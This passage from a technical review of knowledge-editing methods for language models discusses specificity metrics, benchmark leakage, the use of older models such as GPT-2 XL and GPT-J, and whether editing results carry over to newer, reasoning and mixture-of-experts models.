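| AlphaEdit | 45.3% | 32.6% | 63.8% |
| AdaEdit | 48.0% | 13.8% | 43.6% |

All three editors raised token-match scores on facts they should have left alone, and AdaEdit scored highest. But AdaEdit scored worst on self-comparison and changed the model's first token on 86% of the questions.

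Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Edits*, report a similar conflict on GPT-2 XL. The model's zsRE specificity rose from 24.7% to 26.3% after editing with MEMIT. They also added random noise to the numerical representations of CounterFact prompts and compared the model's final internal state before and after editing. On a similarity scale where an unchanged model scores 100, the MEMIT-edited model scored 65. This test needs no listed answers because the noisy prompts do not correspond to particular facts.

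Token match probably rises because thousands of zsRE edits train the model to begin with a short answer. An unedited chat model might start its reply about Hacksaw Ridge with "The", and the edited one with "Hugo". This change would raise token match and lower top-1 overlap even if the model's knowledge of the film stayed the same. So the low overlaps on zsRE probably exaggerate the loss of knowledge, while token match hides it.

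Liu and colleagues also ranked ten editors on each of the two datasets and measured how well the rankings agreed using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. On average, $\tau$ was 0.10 for the usual specificity measures and 0.82 for the self-comparison measures. For edit success, it was 0.98.

The contrast is a little unfair to the usual measures. One of the two figures behind the 0.10 compares preference on CounterFact with token match on zsRE, because zsRE has no false objects. Using exact match on both datasets gives 0.28, which is still far below 0.82. Several of the editors are also variants of MEMIT with almost identical scores, so a difference of 0.1 points can change their order. The test also assumes that an editor with good specificity on one dataset will have it on the other, but an editor might leave the answers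 to zsRE's random questions intact and still damage CounterFact's closely related facts. The gap was similar on the other models, at 0.11 against 0.62 for GPT-2 XL and −0.18 against 0.72 for Qwen2.5.

### Which effects of leakage remain

Self-comparison removes the effect of the baseline. An unedited model always scores 100% on overlap and 0 on KL divergence, however many neighbouring facts it learned in training. Raising the share of those facts it knows from 51% to 90% would no longer add 6 points by itself. Outdated listed answers and differences in wording also stop mattering, because the model doesn't have to match a listed answer.

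It does not remove any effect that leakage has on the edit itself. If the model trained on the CounterFact file, an editor may still need only a small weight change, and the leak would then improve its specificity score. The score would also still include any real tendency of familiar facts to survive edits better or worse.

Leakage might affect top-$k$ overlap directly by making the model more confident. If the model gives Ankara a probability of 0.99, the other nine of its top ten tokens share less than 1%, and a trivial change can replace some of them. Top-10 overlap would then fall even though Ankara was still the top answer. Top-1 overlap and KL divergence would hardly change, which is a good reason to report more than one of these measures.

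Self-comparison also counts every change as damage, so the score falls even if an edit happens to correct a wrong answer about a neighbouring fact. To check whether the model is still accurate, a researcher needs the true answers as well, and could restrict the test to neighbouring facts that the unedited model gets right.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the next token after a question does not capture everything about a longer response, including other valid ways to continue. They also note that the penalty in MEMIT only approximates the damage an edit does. They made all the edits in one batch because successive edits would have made the effect of the penalty harder to isolate, so the sensitivity results may not apply to models edited sequentially.

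## Why do editing studies use older open-weight models?

Many editing studies use models older than CounterFact, mostly because the editing methods already run on them and earlier papers used them, rather than to avoid leakage.

### Which models recent studies edit

Editing studies often use GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B together. *LyapLock* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used all three to study long runs of edits, and *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* used the same three. *The Truth Beneath the Tokens* (Baser, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) also used them, to test whether a learned prompt could bring back facts that an edit had replaced. It used a far newer model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, only to grade some of the answers.

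Other recent studies leave out the two oldest models. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang et al., 2026) edits Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Fu, Bai et al., 2026) uses models up to Qwen3-14B. *ALOE* (2026) includes a Qwen3 model, and *LadderEdit* (2026) reports results on Llama 3 and Mistral-7B.

| Study | Date | Main models edited | Released before CounterFact |
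|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | May 2025 | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B | 2 of 3 |
| *Spectral Characterization* | January 2026 | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B | 2 of 3 |
| Liu and colleagues | January 2026 | GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 1 of 3 |
| Gu and colleagues | April 2026 | Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B | 0 of 2 |
| Fu and colleagues | April 2026 | Llama 3 8B, Falcon3 10B, Qwen3 14B | 0 of 3 |
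| *ALOE* | September 2026 | Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B | 0 of 3 |
| *LadderEdit* | October 2026 | Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B | 0 of 2 |
| Baser and colleagues | November 2026 | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama 3 8B | 2 of 3 |

These are examples and not a survey, so they can't show how common each choice is.

### Is leakage the reason?

Liu and colleagues write that editing researchers typically avoid the latest models because those models may have been trained on the evaluation data. They offer no evidence for this, and no other editing paper seems to give this reason. Wang and colleagues call their three models representative and commonly used, and *Spectral Characterization* calls them widely used in earlier editing work. Other researchers may share the worry without stating it.

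GPT-2 XL and GPT-J were released before CounterFact and cannot have trained on it, which supports avoiding leakage as a reason to use them. The release dates don't support that reason for Llama 3 or Qwen2.5, two of the three models Liu and colleagues used, because both came out more than two years after the dataset.

For zsRE, an early release date helps less because the answers come from Wikipedia. Older models still start from a lower score, though not from zero. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports a pre-edit baseline of 27.8% for GPT-J and 40.9% for Qwen2.5-3B, which has half as many parameters.

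The way studies present their results also suggests that leakage is not the main concern. Liu and colleagues put most of their GPT-2 XL results in an appendix and base the main text on Llama 3, even though GPT-2 XL is the only model in their study that predates CounterFact. *Spectral Characterization* also moves GPT-2 XL to an appendix but keeps GPT-J in the main text. If researchers chose old models to avoid leakage, they would probably present those results more prominently.

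A good reply to this criticism is that exposure is a matter of degree, and Llama 3 probably had less of it than a newer model. CounterFact had been public for 13 months when Llama 3 8B's pretraining text ended in March 2023. By the time Qwen3 came out in April 2025, it had been public for more than three years, and other researchers had built new datasets from it. One of these, the free-text CounterFact-uns that Fu and colleagues use, dates from 2024, so it is too recent to be in Llama 3 8B's pretraining text but could be in Qwen3's. Free text could leak the benchmark more effectively than the original file, which keeps the subject and the false answer in separate fields.

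This is a reason to prefer Llama 3 to Qwen3, and a stronger one to prefer GPT-J to both. The reason is weaker for Qwen2.5, which came out in September 2024 with no stated training-data cutoff. Nobody seems to have measured how much the extra copies change an edit score.

### Setting up an editor for a new model

Practical obstacles explain more of the pattern. Locate-then-edit methods cannot work on commercial models available only through an app or API, which Fu and colleagues consider a weakness of these methods. This limitation explains why researchers use open-weight models, but not why they use older ones, since anyone can also download newer models such as Qwen3.

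An open-weight model still needs preparation before a locate-then-edit method can work on it. MEMIT's objective has an exact solution, which Liu and colleagues write in the form

$$\Delta = (M - WK)\,K^{\top}\big(KK^{\top} + \lambda K_0K_0^{\top}\big)^{-1}.$$

Here $K$ and $M$ hold the keys and new values of the edited facts, $K_0$ holds the keys of other text, and $M - WK$ is the gap between what the layer should produce and what it produces now. To use the formula on a new model, a researcher has to do three things:

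1. Choose the layers to edit, for example by repeating the noise experiment from the ROME paper.
2. Estimate $K_0K_0^{\top}$ for each of those layers. Keys are a model's own internal activations, so the estimate for one model is useless for another. Baser and colleagues ran 100,000 Wikipedia samples for every edited layer. In Llama 3 8B, a key has 14,336 components, so the matrix for each layer has about 206 million entries.
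3. Find settings that work, including $\lambda$ and the learning rate for the search that produces each new value in $M$.

For the familiar models, other researchers have already done most of this. Baser and colleagues list the settings they used:

| | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 48 | 28 | 32 |
| Edited layers | 13–17 | 3–8 | 4–8 |
| Steps in the search for a new value | 20 | 25 | 25 |
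| Learning rate of that search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| $\lambda$ | 20,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 |

The right settings for a fourth model would be hard to guess from this table. The edited layers lie roughly 27% to 35% of the way through GPT-2 XL, but 13% to 25% of the way through Llama 3. Baser and colleagues say the settings follow the original MEMIT configurations, but MEMIT came out in 2022, so someone must have worked out the Llama 3 values later. Liu and colleagues also took their layers from earlier work, using layers 4 to 8 for both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

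Settings that suit one model can fail on another. When Baser and colleagues trained the prompt for their recovery method, a learning rate that worked on GPT-2 XL made the training diverge on Llama 3. The standard deviation of Llama 3's input token embeddings is about one-fifth of GPT-2 XL's, so the same learning rate was far too large. Their method is not an editor, but editors also depend on learning rates.

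A study may exclude a model because an editing method has no published settings for it. Gu and colleagues left out Mistral-7B because AlphaEdit lacks such settings for the model and scored zero on it. The model's age was not a factor, since Mistral-7B is from 2023 and they kept Llama 3, which is from 2024.

### Code that expects a familiar architecture

An editor's code may also fail, or appear to fail, on a new model. Suresh and Hariharan tried AlphaEdit's published code on five models that its original paper did not cover. It worked on Qwen2.5-3B and two small Llama 3.2 models, but not on Phi-3 or Gemma 2. The code relies on particular parameter names, a particular layer structure and a particular way of finding the subject in the prompt.

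Suresh and Hariharan suspect that differences in architecture caused both failures. Phi-3 merges several weight matrices that Llama keeps separate, which may prevent the code from finding the right place to edit. Gemma 2 has an extra normalization step. In Llama 3, the output of the edited matrix is added directly to the model's running state $h$, giving

$$h + (W+\Delta)k ,$$

so the edit shifts the state by exactly $\Delta k$. Gemma 2 first rescales that output with a function $N$, which gives

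$$h + N\big((W+\Delta)k\big).$$

The shift is no longer $\Delta k$, so the value that AlphaEdit calculated may not reach the next layer as intended.

They did not test these explanations by changing the architecture or adapting the editor. They also found that part of the Gemma 2 failure came from a scoring error. Gemma 2's tokenizer added a start marker before each answer, so the code checked the wrong positions.

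There may be a similar error in the Phi-3 results, although Suresh and Hariharan report that the evaluation code ran correctly. Even before editing, Phi-3 seemed to assign Paris and Berlin about equal probability when only one was right. It scored 46% for edit success and 54% for specificity on CounterFact, close to what guessing between two objects would give. A 3.8-billion-parameter model from 2024 should do better than that, so the code was probably misreading its answers. Anyone who switches to a new model has to separate errors like these from real failures of the editing method.

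Whether an editor works with a model doesn't depend only on the model's age. Yang and colleagues ran all their editors in the EasyEdit toolkit and had to leave out MEND for Llama 3 because the two were incompatible. But Fu and colleagues report results for ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on Qwen3-14B.

### Comparing with earlier results

Researchers who propose a new editor want to show that it beats the old ones, and this is easiest on the models that earlier papers used. *MetaKE* (2026) describes its experiments as directly comparable to earlier editing work, and Yang and colleagues say they chose their models in line with previous research. AlphaEdit's original paper tested Llama 3, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, so researchers who later test the same three models can compare their results with published ones.

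Suresh and Hariharan's study shows why it is useful to reuse the models from earlier papers. When they repeated AlphaEdit's CounterFact experiments on the original models, edit success came within 0.4 points of the published scores and specificity within 1.1 points. But another score, which measures how closely the edited model's longer responses resemble reference text about the new fact, was 3.4 on Llama 3 instead of the published 32.4. They traced part of the problem to a likely fault in the code that generates text, but could not fully resolve it. If they had used a different model, they could not have known whether the gap came from the code or the model.

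Using the same model does not make two results comparable by itself. The table shows AlphaEdit's scores on Llama 3 in two studies, each after 2,000 CounterFact edits:

| | All edits in one batch (Liu and colleagues) | 20 batches of 100 (Suresh and Hariharan) |
|---|---|---|
| Specificity before editing | 89.3% | 89.5% |
| Edit success | 95.6% | 99.3% |
| Generalization | 77.2% | 93.4% |
| Specificity | 87.2% | 69.0% |

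The two baselines are almost identical, but specificity after editing differs by 18 points. The most obvious difference between the experiments is the number of batches. A reader who compared a new editor's score with the wrong column could easily misjudge the editor.

Many studies also have less need for older models as a basis for comparison, because they run the competing editors themselves. Wang and colleagues tested their method against six others over 10,000 edits. They could have done this on a newer model, as long as all seven methods ran on it, and lost only the ability to check their results against earlier papers. But each new study on the same three models adds to the published results for them, which gives the next researcher more reason to use them.

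### Memory and running time

Editing a model can take much more memory than running it. Gu and colleagues report that RLEdit, an editor that learns its weight changes by reinforcement learning, needs 79.86 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. That would almost fill an 80 GB graphics processor, a common size in research labs, and they limited their study to models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. With 80 GB, Yang and colleagues could make 1,000 edits at once with MEMIT but only 16 with MEND.

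Small models also save time. Memory was less of a problem for Baser and colleagues, whose processor had 141 GB of it. Their search for a text prompt that reverses MEMIT's edits took 1.4 hours on GPT-2 XL, 2.8 hours on GPT-J and 6.3 hours on Llama 3. They ran the search for five editors, including MEMIT. If the other four took as long as MEMIT, the total was about 52 hours, 60% of it on Llama 3.

These limits explain why researchers choose small models, but a small model does not have to be old. *ALOE* uses Qwen3-8B, which is newer than Llama 3 8B and about the same size.

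### Base models and chat models

CounterFact's unfinished sentences suit GPT-2 XL and GPT-J because these base models have learned only to continue text. A chat model has also been trained to reply to users, so it may not complete the sentence with the answer. None of these studies gives this as a reason for choosing base models.

Baser and colleagues provide a rough check. They asked unedited models to complete CounterFact prompts, then scored the responses by whether a language model judged them correct and, separately, by whether they began with the listed answer.

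| Unedited model | Judged correct | Begins with the listed answer | Second score as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (base) | 21.7% | 14.6% | 67% |
| GPT-J (base) | 33.0% | 19.5% | 59% |
| Llama 3 8B (chat) | 52.8% | 29.1% | 55% |

Llama 3 reaches the answer least directly, as expected, but GPT-J is nearly as indirect, so the difference may have little to do with chat training.

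Other tests need a model that can follow instructions. Gu and colleagues wanted to know whether an edit changes what a model treats as true or only what it writes, so they gave edited models multiple-choice questions with the old and new answers as options. One version added a third option, "uncertain". GPT-J did not follow instructions well enough for this, so they used the chat versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The training data of both models could have included zsRE, the dataset in their study. Even before editing, Llama 3 gave the new answer to 34% of the questions, according to the language model that graded its responses.

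The multiple-choice test showed a problem that the usual scores did not show. After Llama 3 was edited with RLEdit, it gave the new answer in 72.5% of free responses. When it had to choose between answers, it picked the new one only 41.9% of the time, up from 33.7% before the edit.

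## Do results on older models hold for newer ones?

Suppose an editing method reaches 99% edit success on GPT-J, ahead of other methods. This result could hold for Qwen3 in three senses. The method could reach about 99% there too (same scores). It could still beat the other methods, even if all the scores change (same ranking). Or edits could work, or fail, for the same reason in both models (same mechanism). One can hold without the others. For example, two models may store facts in the same layers but give different scores because one needs a larger weight change.

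A controlled test would run the same edits on two generations of one model family, using models of the same size and with the same kind of chat training. No published study seems to have done this. Existing comparisons change the size, family or tuning along with the generation, and the two most useful ones leave out GPT-2 XL and GPT-J.

### Do the scores carry over?

The most direct comparison is in *ALOE*, which introduces an editor of the same name and tests it against five established ones on Llama-2-7B (2023), Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) and Qwen3-8B (2025). Each model received long streams of edits: 839 from CounterFact, 1,301 from zsRE and 1,266 from KnowEdit. *ALOE* measures edit success by exact match, and specificity by how often the edited model responds to an unrelated prompt exactly as it did before.

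| Edit success after 839 CounterFact edits | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | Very low | Very low | 97.9% |
| MEMIT | 5.6% | Very low | 85.9% |

ROME and MEMIT succeeded on Qwen3, but they also changed responses that should have stayed the same. ROME's specificity was 20% or lower, so most of those responses changed. MEMIT changed fewer of them.

AlphaEdit survived the streams on both Llama models, but with very different results:

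| AlphaEdit | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| CounterFact, edit success | 82.1% | 98.2% |
| CounterFact, generalization | 12.9% | 81.3% |
| CounterFact, specificity | 83.8% | 32.5% |
| zsRE, edit success | 97.7% | 99.4% |
| zsRE, generalization | 89.1% | 90.1% |
| zsRE, specificity | 100% | 52.7% |

On zsRE, AlphaEdit's edit success and generalization on Llama 3.1 were within two points of its Llama 2 results, but its specificity was 47 points lower.

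These results warrant caution because the paper promotes its own editor. It ran the other editors with their published configurations where the EasyEdit toolkit supported them, so their low scores may reflect poor settings rather than weak methods. Its own editor reached at least 95.5% edit success and 98.1% specificity on every model and dataset, but its generalization was only 22% to 47%.

### A second study disagrees about Qwen3

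Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, found almost the opposite for ROME. They tested up to eleven methods on six models, first with one edit at a time and then with a whole dataset of edits in sequence. The models generated their answers freely, and another language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded them. Its grades matched human grades in 96% of 250 sampled cases.

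On Qwen3-14B, ROME succeeded on 68.5% of single zsRE edits but 0.08% after the full sequence of edits. *ALOE* reports 98.1% for Qwen3-8B on the same dataset. Both studies used EasyEdit and probably the same 1,301 edits, since one correct answer in 1,301 is 0.08%.

The difference in model size seems too small to explain such a gap. Stricter scoring explains some of it, since free generation with a judge usually lowers editors' scores by tens of points, but it rarely lowers them from 98% to zero. Another possibility is that the Qwen3 run in *ALOE* reset the model between edits. High edit success with low specificity would fit this, because even single ROME edits change many other answers. In a token-level check by Ren and colleagues, only 2.8% of answers to unrelated questions stayed exactly the same. But this is a guess, and *ALOE* describes the edits as continuous streams.

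The two studies also disagree about AlphaEdit. *ALOE* reports 97.7% edit success on zsRE for Llama-2-7B. Ren and colleagues could not get AlphaEdit to work on the chat version of that model. It scored zero after a sequence of edits, even with the original code. Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where *ALOE* reports 99.4% and Ren and colleagues report 69.5%. AlphaEdit scored 37.2% when Ren and colleagues ran the original code on that model with a weaker penalty on large weight changes.

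Results for the same editor on the same model can differ by 30 points or more between set-ups. Unless researchers use the same set-up for both models, they cannot attribute a gap of that size between GPT-J and Qwen3 to the models.

Ren and colleagues' own results are at least comparable with each other. Two of their models come close to a clean test of generation, because both are Llama chat models of similar size:

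| Edit success after the full zsRE sequence | Llama-2-7B-Chat (2023) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (2024) | Qwen3-14B (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.2% |
| ROME | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| WISE | 8.2% | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| GRACE | 49.0% | 60.3% | 58.8% |
| AlphaEdit | Failed | 69.5% | Not reported |
| SCR | 80.7% | 84.4% | 85.4% |

SCR (Selective Contextual Reasoning) looks up relevant new facts and adds them to the prompt without changing the model's weights. Apart from AlphaEdit, the methods scored within about 12 points of each other across the three models, and ROME collapsed on all three.

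The first row shows that the unedited models already gave the new answer to only 2% or 3% of the questions, and the newest model did so least often. Leaked answers can therefore add at most 2 or 3 percentage points to a score, which is too little to explain the larger differences between models here.

The damage that editing does to other facts also has no simple relationship to a model's age. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, MEMIT reduced specificity more in GPT-2 XL than in Llama 3, but less than in Qwen2.5.

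### Does the ranking carry over?

After long sequences of edits, the methods rank in broadly the same order on all three models in Ren and colleagues' table. SCR came first on all three, and GRACE was well ahead of WISE and ROME. The exception is AlphaEdit, which beat GRACE on Llama 3.1, lost to it on Llama-2-13B (28.1% against 47.4%) and failed on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

The ranking of methods is less stable for single edits. The study tested eight methods on both Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-14B, and the two models' rankings by edit success have a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.57. AdaLoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, dropped from 58.8% on Llama 2 to 22.8% on Qwen3, while ROME rose from 57.4% to 68.5%. Part of the disagreement comes from SCR, whose score on Qwen3 looks odd because it was 49.3% with one new fact to look up but 85.4% with the whole dataset. Without SCR, $\tau$ is 0.71.

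In *ALOE*, the ranking of the editors AlphaEdit and ROME reverses on Qwen3. AlphaEdit had far higher edit success than ROME on CounterFact with both Llama models. On Qwen3, ROME scored between 97.9% and 98.6% on the three datasets, and AlphaEdit scored much lower. GRACE had high edit success only on Llama 2 and dropped to 41.4% on CounterFact with Qwen3. Ren and colleagues, however, found that GRACE did slightly better on Qwen3 than on Llama 2.

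If several studies agree that one editor works and another destroys the model, a researcher can probably rely on that older result. An advantage of a few points on GPT-J is a poor guide to which editor will do better on a current model.

### Models that reason before answering

GPT-2 XL and GPT-J start answering immediately, while many newer models first write out a chain of reasoning, which gives an edit more opportunities to fail.

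Ren and colleagues tested this with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that DeepSeek trained on the written reasoning of a larger model. The distilled model has the same size, architecture and pretraining as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so comparing the two mostly shows the effect of the later training. After a sequence of edits, AlphaEdit's edit success on zsRE was 46% on the distilled model and 69.5% on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

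That comparison probably understates the difference. The reasoning model's scores are whole percentages, which suggests it was tested on 100 facts, while the ordinary model had been given all 1,301. The ordinary model still scored 83% after 50 edits and 84% after 200.

In one failed edit from the transcripts, Dagobert was supposed to become the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. The edited model's output began with "Dagobert?", but its reasoning then identified Eteocles as a king of the Franks, and its final answer was Clovis I. A scoring method that checks only the first few tokens would count this edit as a success.

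Edits can also damage the ability to reason. Ren and colleagues gave the edited model five sets of mathematics problems, and its average accuracy changed as follows:

| Number of edits | ROME | AlphaEdit | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53.5% | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 53.9% | 0.0% |
| 100 | 0.0% | 53.1% | 0.0% |

AlphaEdit preserved mathematical reasoning almost perfectly, even though fewer than half of its edits worked. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell from 28.8% to 24.8% after 100 AlphaEdit edits. Scores with RECT, a variant of ROME that limits the weight change, also dropped to almost zero after 100 edits. The drop reported for RECT after 10 edits is less reliable, because two of the five scores are identical to the second decimal, which looks like a copying error.

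An experiment on GPT-J could not have revealed most of this, since GPT-J can solve few such problems even before editing.

### Does the mechanism carry over?

ROME and MEMIT change feed-forward layers because experiments on GPT models located factual recall there. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated those experiments on 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They tested each model on 100 CounterFact facts that it already answered correctly.

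In this noise test, the effect of restoring one internal state is the gain in the probability of the right answer $o$:

$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(o) - P_{\text{noisy}}(o).$$

In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, early feed-forward layers had the largest effects. In Qwen2.5-1.5B and a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Qwen, the largest effects came from early attention layers, which move information between tokens.

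This split seems to depend more on a model's family than on its generation. Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 both came out in September 2024, but here Llama 3.2 resembles GPT-2 XL rather than Qwen2.5, even though GPT-2 XL is five years older.

The result for Qwen is less certain than the one for GPT and Llama. When Choe and colleagues disabled the early attention layers with the method from the ROME paper, recall barely fell. They concluded that this method does not suppress attention properly and set the layers' output to zero instead, which supported their first result. The four models they present in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

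Ren and colleagues' single ROME edits worked better on Qwen3-14B than on Llama-2-13B, even though ROME changes feed-forward layers and Qwen models may recall facts mainly through attention. *ALOE* notes that the layer where tracing locates a fact need not be the easiest one to edit, so an editor can succeed in a new model even if the original explanation for its success is wrong for that model.

An editor's mechanism can also carry over to other models when its scores do not. The ALOE editor gives each edit a vector that determines which hidden states it applies to. The same training procedure worked on three other model families without retuning, and the vectors separated relevant prompts from irrelevant ones with an AUC of 0.997 to 0.998. The quality of the edited models' final answers did not carry over as well.

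#### Why long sequences of edits fail

Ren and colleagues also propose a general explanation for why edits damage models. A model's hidden states vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. If an edit moves them by $c_k$ in direction $k$, the relative change is

$$R_k = \frac{\sqrt{n}\,|c_k|}{\sigma_k},$$

where $\sigma_k/\sqrt{n}$ is the typical size of the unedited model's own variation in that direction, measured on $n$ texts. If this variation is normally 0.001, a shift of 0.01 gives $R_k = 10$. The same shift gives only 0.01 in a direction where the variation is normally 1.

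The conditions for this problem exist in several models. In layer 30, the ratio of the largest $\sigma_k$ to the smallest is about 130 million in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 65 million in Llama-2-13B. T5-3B, an older model with a different architecture, also has very uneven directions, but the effect of an edit varies much more between its layers.

Ren and colleagues compared the ten main directions before and after many edits. A score of 1 means the directions stayed the same, and 0 means they are unrelated.

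| ROME edits | Llama-2-13B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| 100 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 | Below 0.01 |

After the full zsRE sequence with AlphaEdit, the scores were still between 0.94 and 0.97. This matches the difference in how the two editors perform, and the pattern is the same in all three models. But the measure is noisy. On Llama-2-13B, it was 0.004 after nine ROME edits and back to 0.99 after ten.

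The evidence that large values of $R_k$ cause the failures is weaker. In most of the layers measured in Llama 3.1, a single ROME or AlphaEdit edit pushes $R_k$ above 1 in more than 99.9% of directions, yet about 80% of single edits succeed. Over longer sequences of edits, higher values were associated with lower edit success for ROME and MEMIT, but not clearly for AlphaEdit. Ren and colleagues call their theory a falsifiable hypothesis. They did not report these measurements for Qwen3, the model family on which the two studies disagree most.

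### Mixture-of-experts models

All the models above are dense, so every token uses all the parameters. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) points out that leading models such as GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.6 have moved to a mixture-of-experts design. In these models, a router sends each token to a few of many small networks, called experts. Results on dense models, old or new, may not apply to them.

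Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, explain what changes for an editor. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each such layer has 128 experts and uses 8 of them per token. The layer's output is

$$v = \sum_{n} g_n E_n(u),$$

where $u$ is the input, $E_n(u)$ is the output of expert $n$ and $g_n$ is the weight that the router gives it. This creates three problems:

- **Cost.** Calculating the best change for all the experts together means solving a system 128 times as wide as for one expert. The time needed grows with the cube of the width, so it takes about two million times as long.
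- **Shared output.** If the router gives an expert a weight of 0.2, a change to that expert alone has to be five times as large to have the full effect.
- **Changed routing.** An edit in one layer alters the input to later routers, which may then pick different experts. Gu, Wei and colleagues measure this as the number of experts chosen both before and after the edit, divided by the number chosen at either time. If six of eight stay the same, the score is $6/10$, or 0.6.

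MoEEdit updates experts one at a time. It also applies AlphaEdit's central idea to each expert separately, allowing only changes that leave the expert's output for existing knowledge almost unchanged. In its reported results, MoEEdit clearly beats adapted dense-model editors on CounterFact and zsRE. AlphaEdit's idea therefore seems useful beyond dense models, although researchers cannot apply its original formula directly or assume similar scores.

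### How old are the models in other research?

Researchers in other fields also test superseded models. Several bibliometric studies from 2026 measured how far applied evaluations, such as tests of chatbots on medical questions, lag behind model releases. None of these studies covers model editing.

*When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026. The newest model in each had a median age of 474 days at publication. Of the publications from 2026 whose model had an identifiable successor, 97% appeared after the successor's release. It also cites an analysis of 5,343 medical papers by Kim and colleagues, which found a median model age of 14.2 months.

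In *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) studied a sample of 11,628 medical records. They could calculate a delay for 5,775 of them, and the mean delay rose from 1.33 quarters in early 2023 to 6.08 in mid-2026. Randomized trials used especially old models, but the difference disappeared among studies of model families that were still receiving updates. They therefore blame the choice of model rather than the time careful research takes.

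The largest study, *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), measured the gap in capability instead of time. It screened 112,303 records and included 18,574 papers from medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. On an index where GPT-5 scores 150, the median paper's model was 10.45 points behind the best model available at the time of testing. This median gap is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it grew by about 4 points a year. Few papers give a test date, so many of the dates are estimates. Among the 746 scored papers that do give one, the median gap was only 3.52 points.

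In the eight editing studies in the table of edited models above, the newest model each study edits has a median age of about 18 months. This is roughly comparable to Gabashvili's figure of 474 days (about 16 months), which is measured the same way. Eight selected studies cannot establish a typical figure, but they suggest that editing research is unusual more for the much older models it also uses than for the age of its newest ones. Half of the eight also edit GPT-2 XL, which came out in 2019.

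### When a finding can outlast its model

An old model does not make a finding wrong. As Gringras and Salahshoor put it, "Distance from the frontier is not distance from truth."

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, separates the age of a model from what he calls claim currency, or how well a conclusion holds after models change. His audit of 40 publications found a median model age of 281 days, and only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor. He expects scores and rankings to go out of date quickly, but an error pattern or mechanism may persist even when scores change. To check this, he recommends retesting representative failures and stating in advance which mechanism should generalize. Nobody has validated this proposal yet, but it suits model editing well. "ROME scores 100% on GPT-2 XL" is a claim about one model, whereas "repeated ROME edits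 disrupt the main directions of a model's hidden states" could apply to many.

Similar scores on an older and a newer model don't show that both rely on the same mechanism, because two models can fail for different reasons. To show that the mechanism is the same, researchers would have to repeat the internal measurement on the newer model, as Choe and colleagues did for factual recall, and also intervene on the model. For example, if feed-forward layers still hold the facts, editing the layers that tracing identifies should work better than editing others, or do less damage.

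Researchers could test the explanation from the Llama models on Qwen3, where results are disputed, by running ROME on Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B with the same code and settings. They would record edit success and the change in the main directions after 1, 10, 100 and 1,301 edits. If the directions break down and edit success collapses on both models, the explanation gains support and the *ALOE* result is probably an artefact. If the directions break down but edit success stays near 98%, the explanation is wrong, at least for Qwen3. If the directions stay stable on the 8B model alone, the mechanism may be right but depend on something that differs between the two models.

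## How can editing be tested on current models without leakage?

Researchers can keep leaked answers out of an edit test by choosing facts the model cannot have learned, by removing questions it already answers, or by using a model whose training data they know. None of the five main designs blocks every form of leakage on a large current model, so a careful test needs more than one.

| Design | Leakage it blocks | Main cost | How long it lasts |
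|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits | Sources and later events | The new fact contradicts related knowledge | Until a model trains on the dataset |
| Fresh facts | Test items, sources and most later events | Regular rebuilding | Until a newer model's cutoff passes the facts |
| Simulated futures | Test items, sources and later events | Checking by hand; few old facts to replace | Until a model trains on the dataset or the dates arrive |
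| Filtering for each model | Any leak that already produces the new answer | Different questions for each model | Researchers can repeat it for any model |
| Known training data | Any leak that researchers can search for or exclude | Few models, some of them tiny | As long as the model is worth studying |

### Counterfactual edits

A false answer such as Glasgow can leak into training data only through the dataset, and a researcher can prevent that by generating new false facts and keeping them private. This is easy because a program can swap one city for another. The main drawback is that the false fact contradicts everything else the model has learned about the subject.

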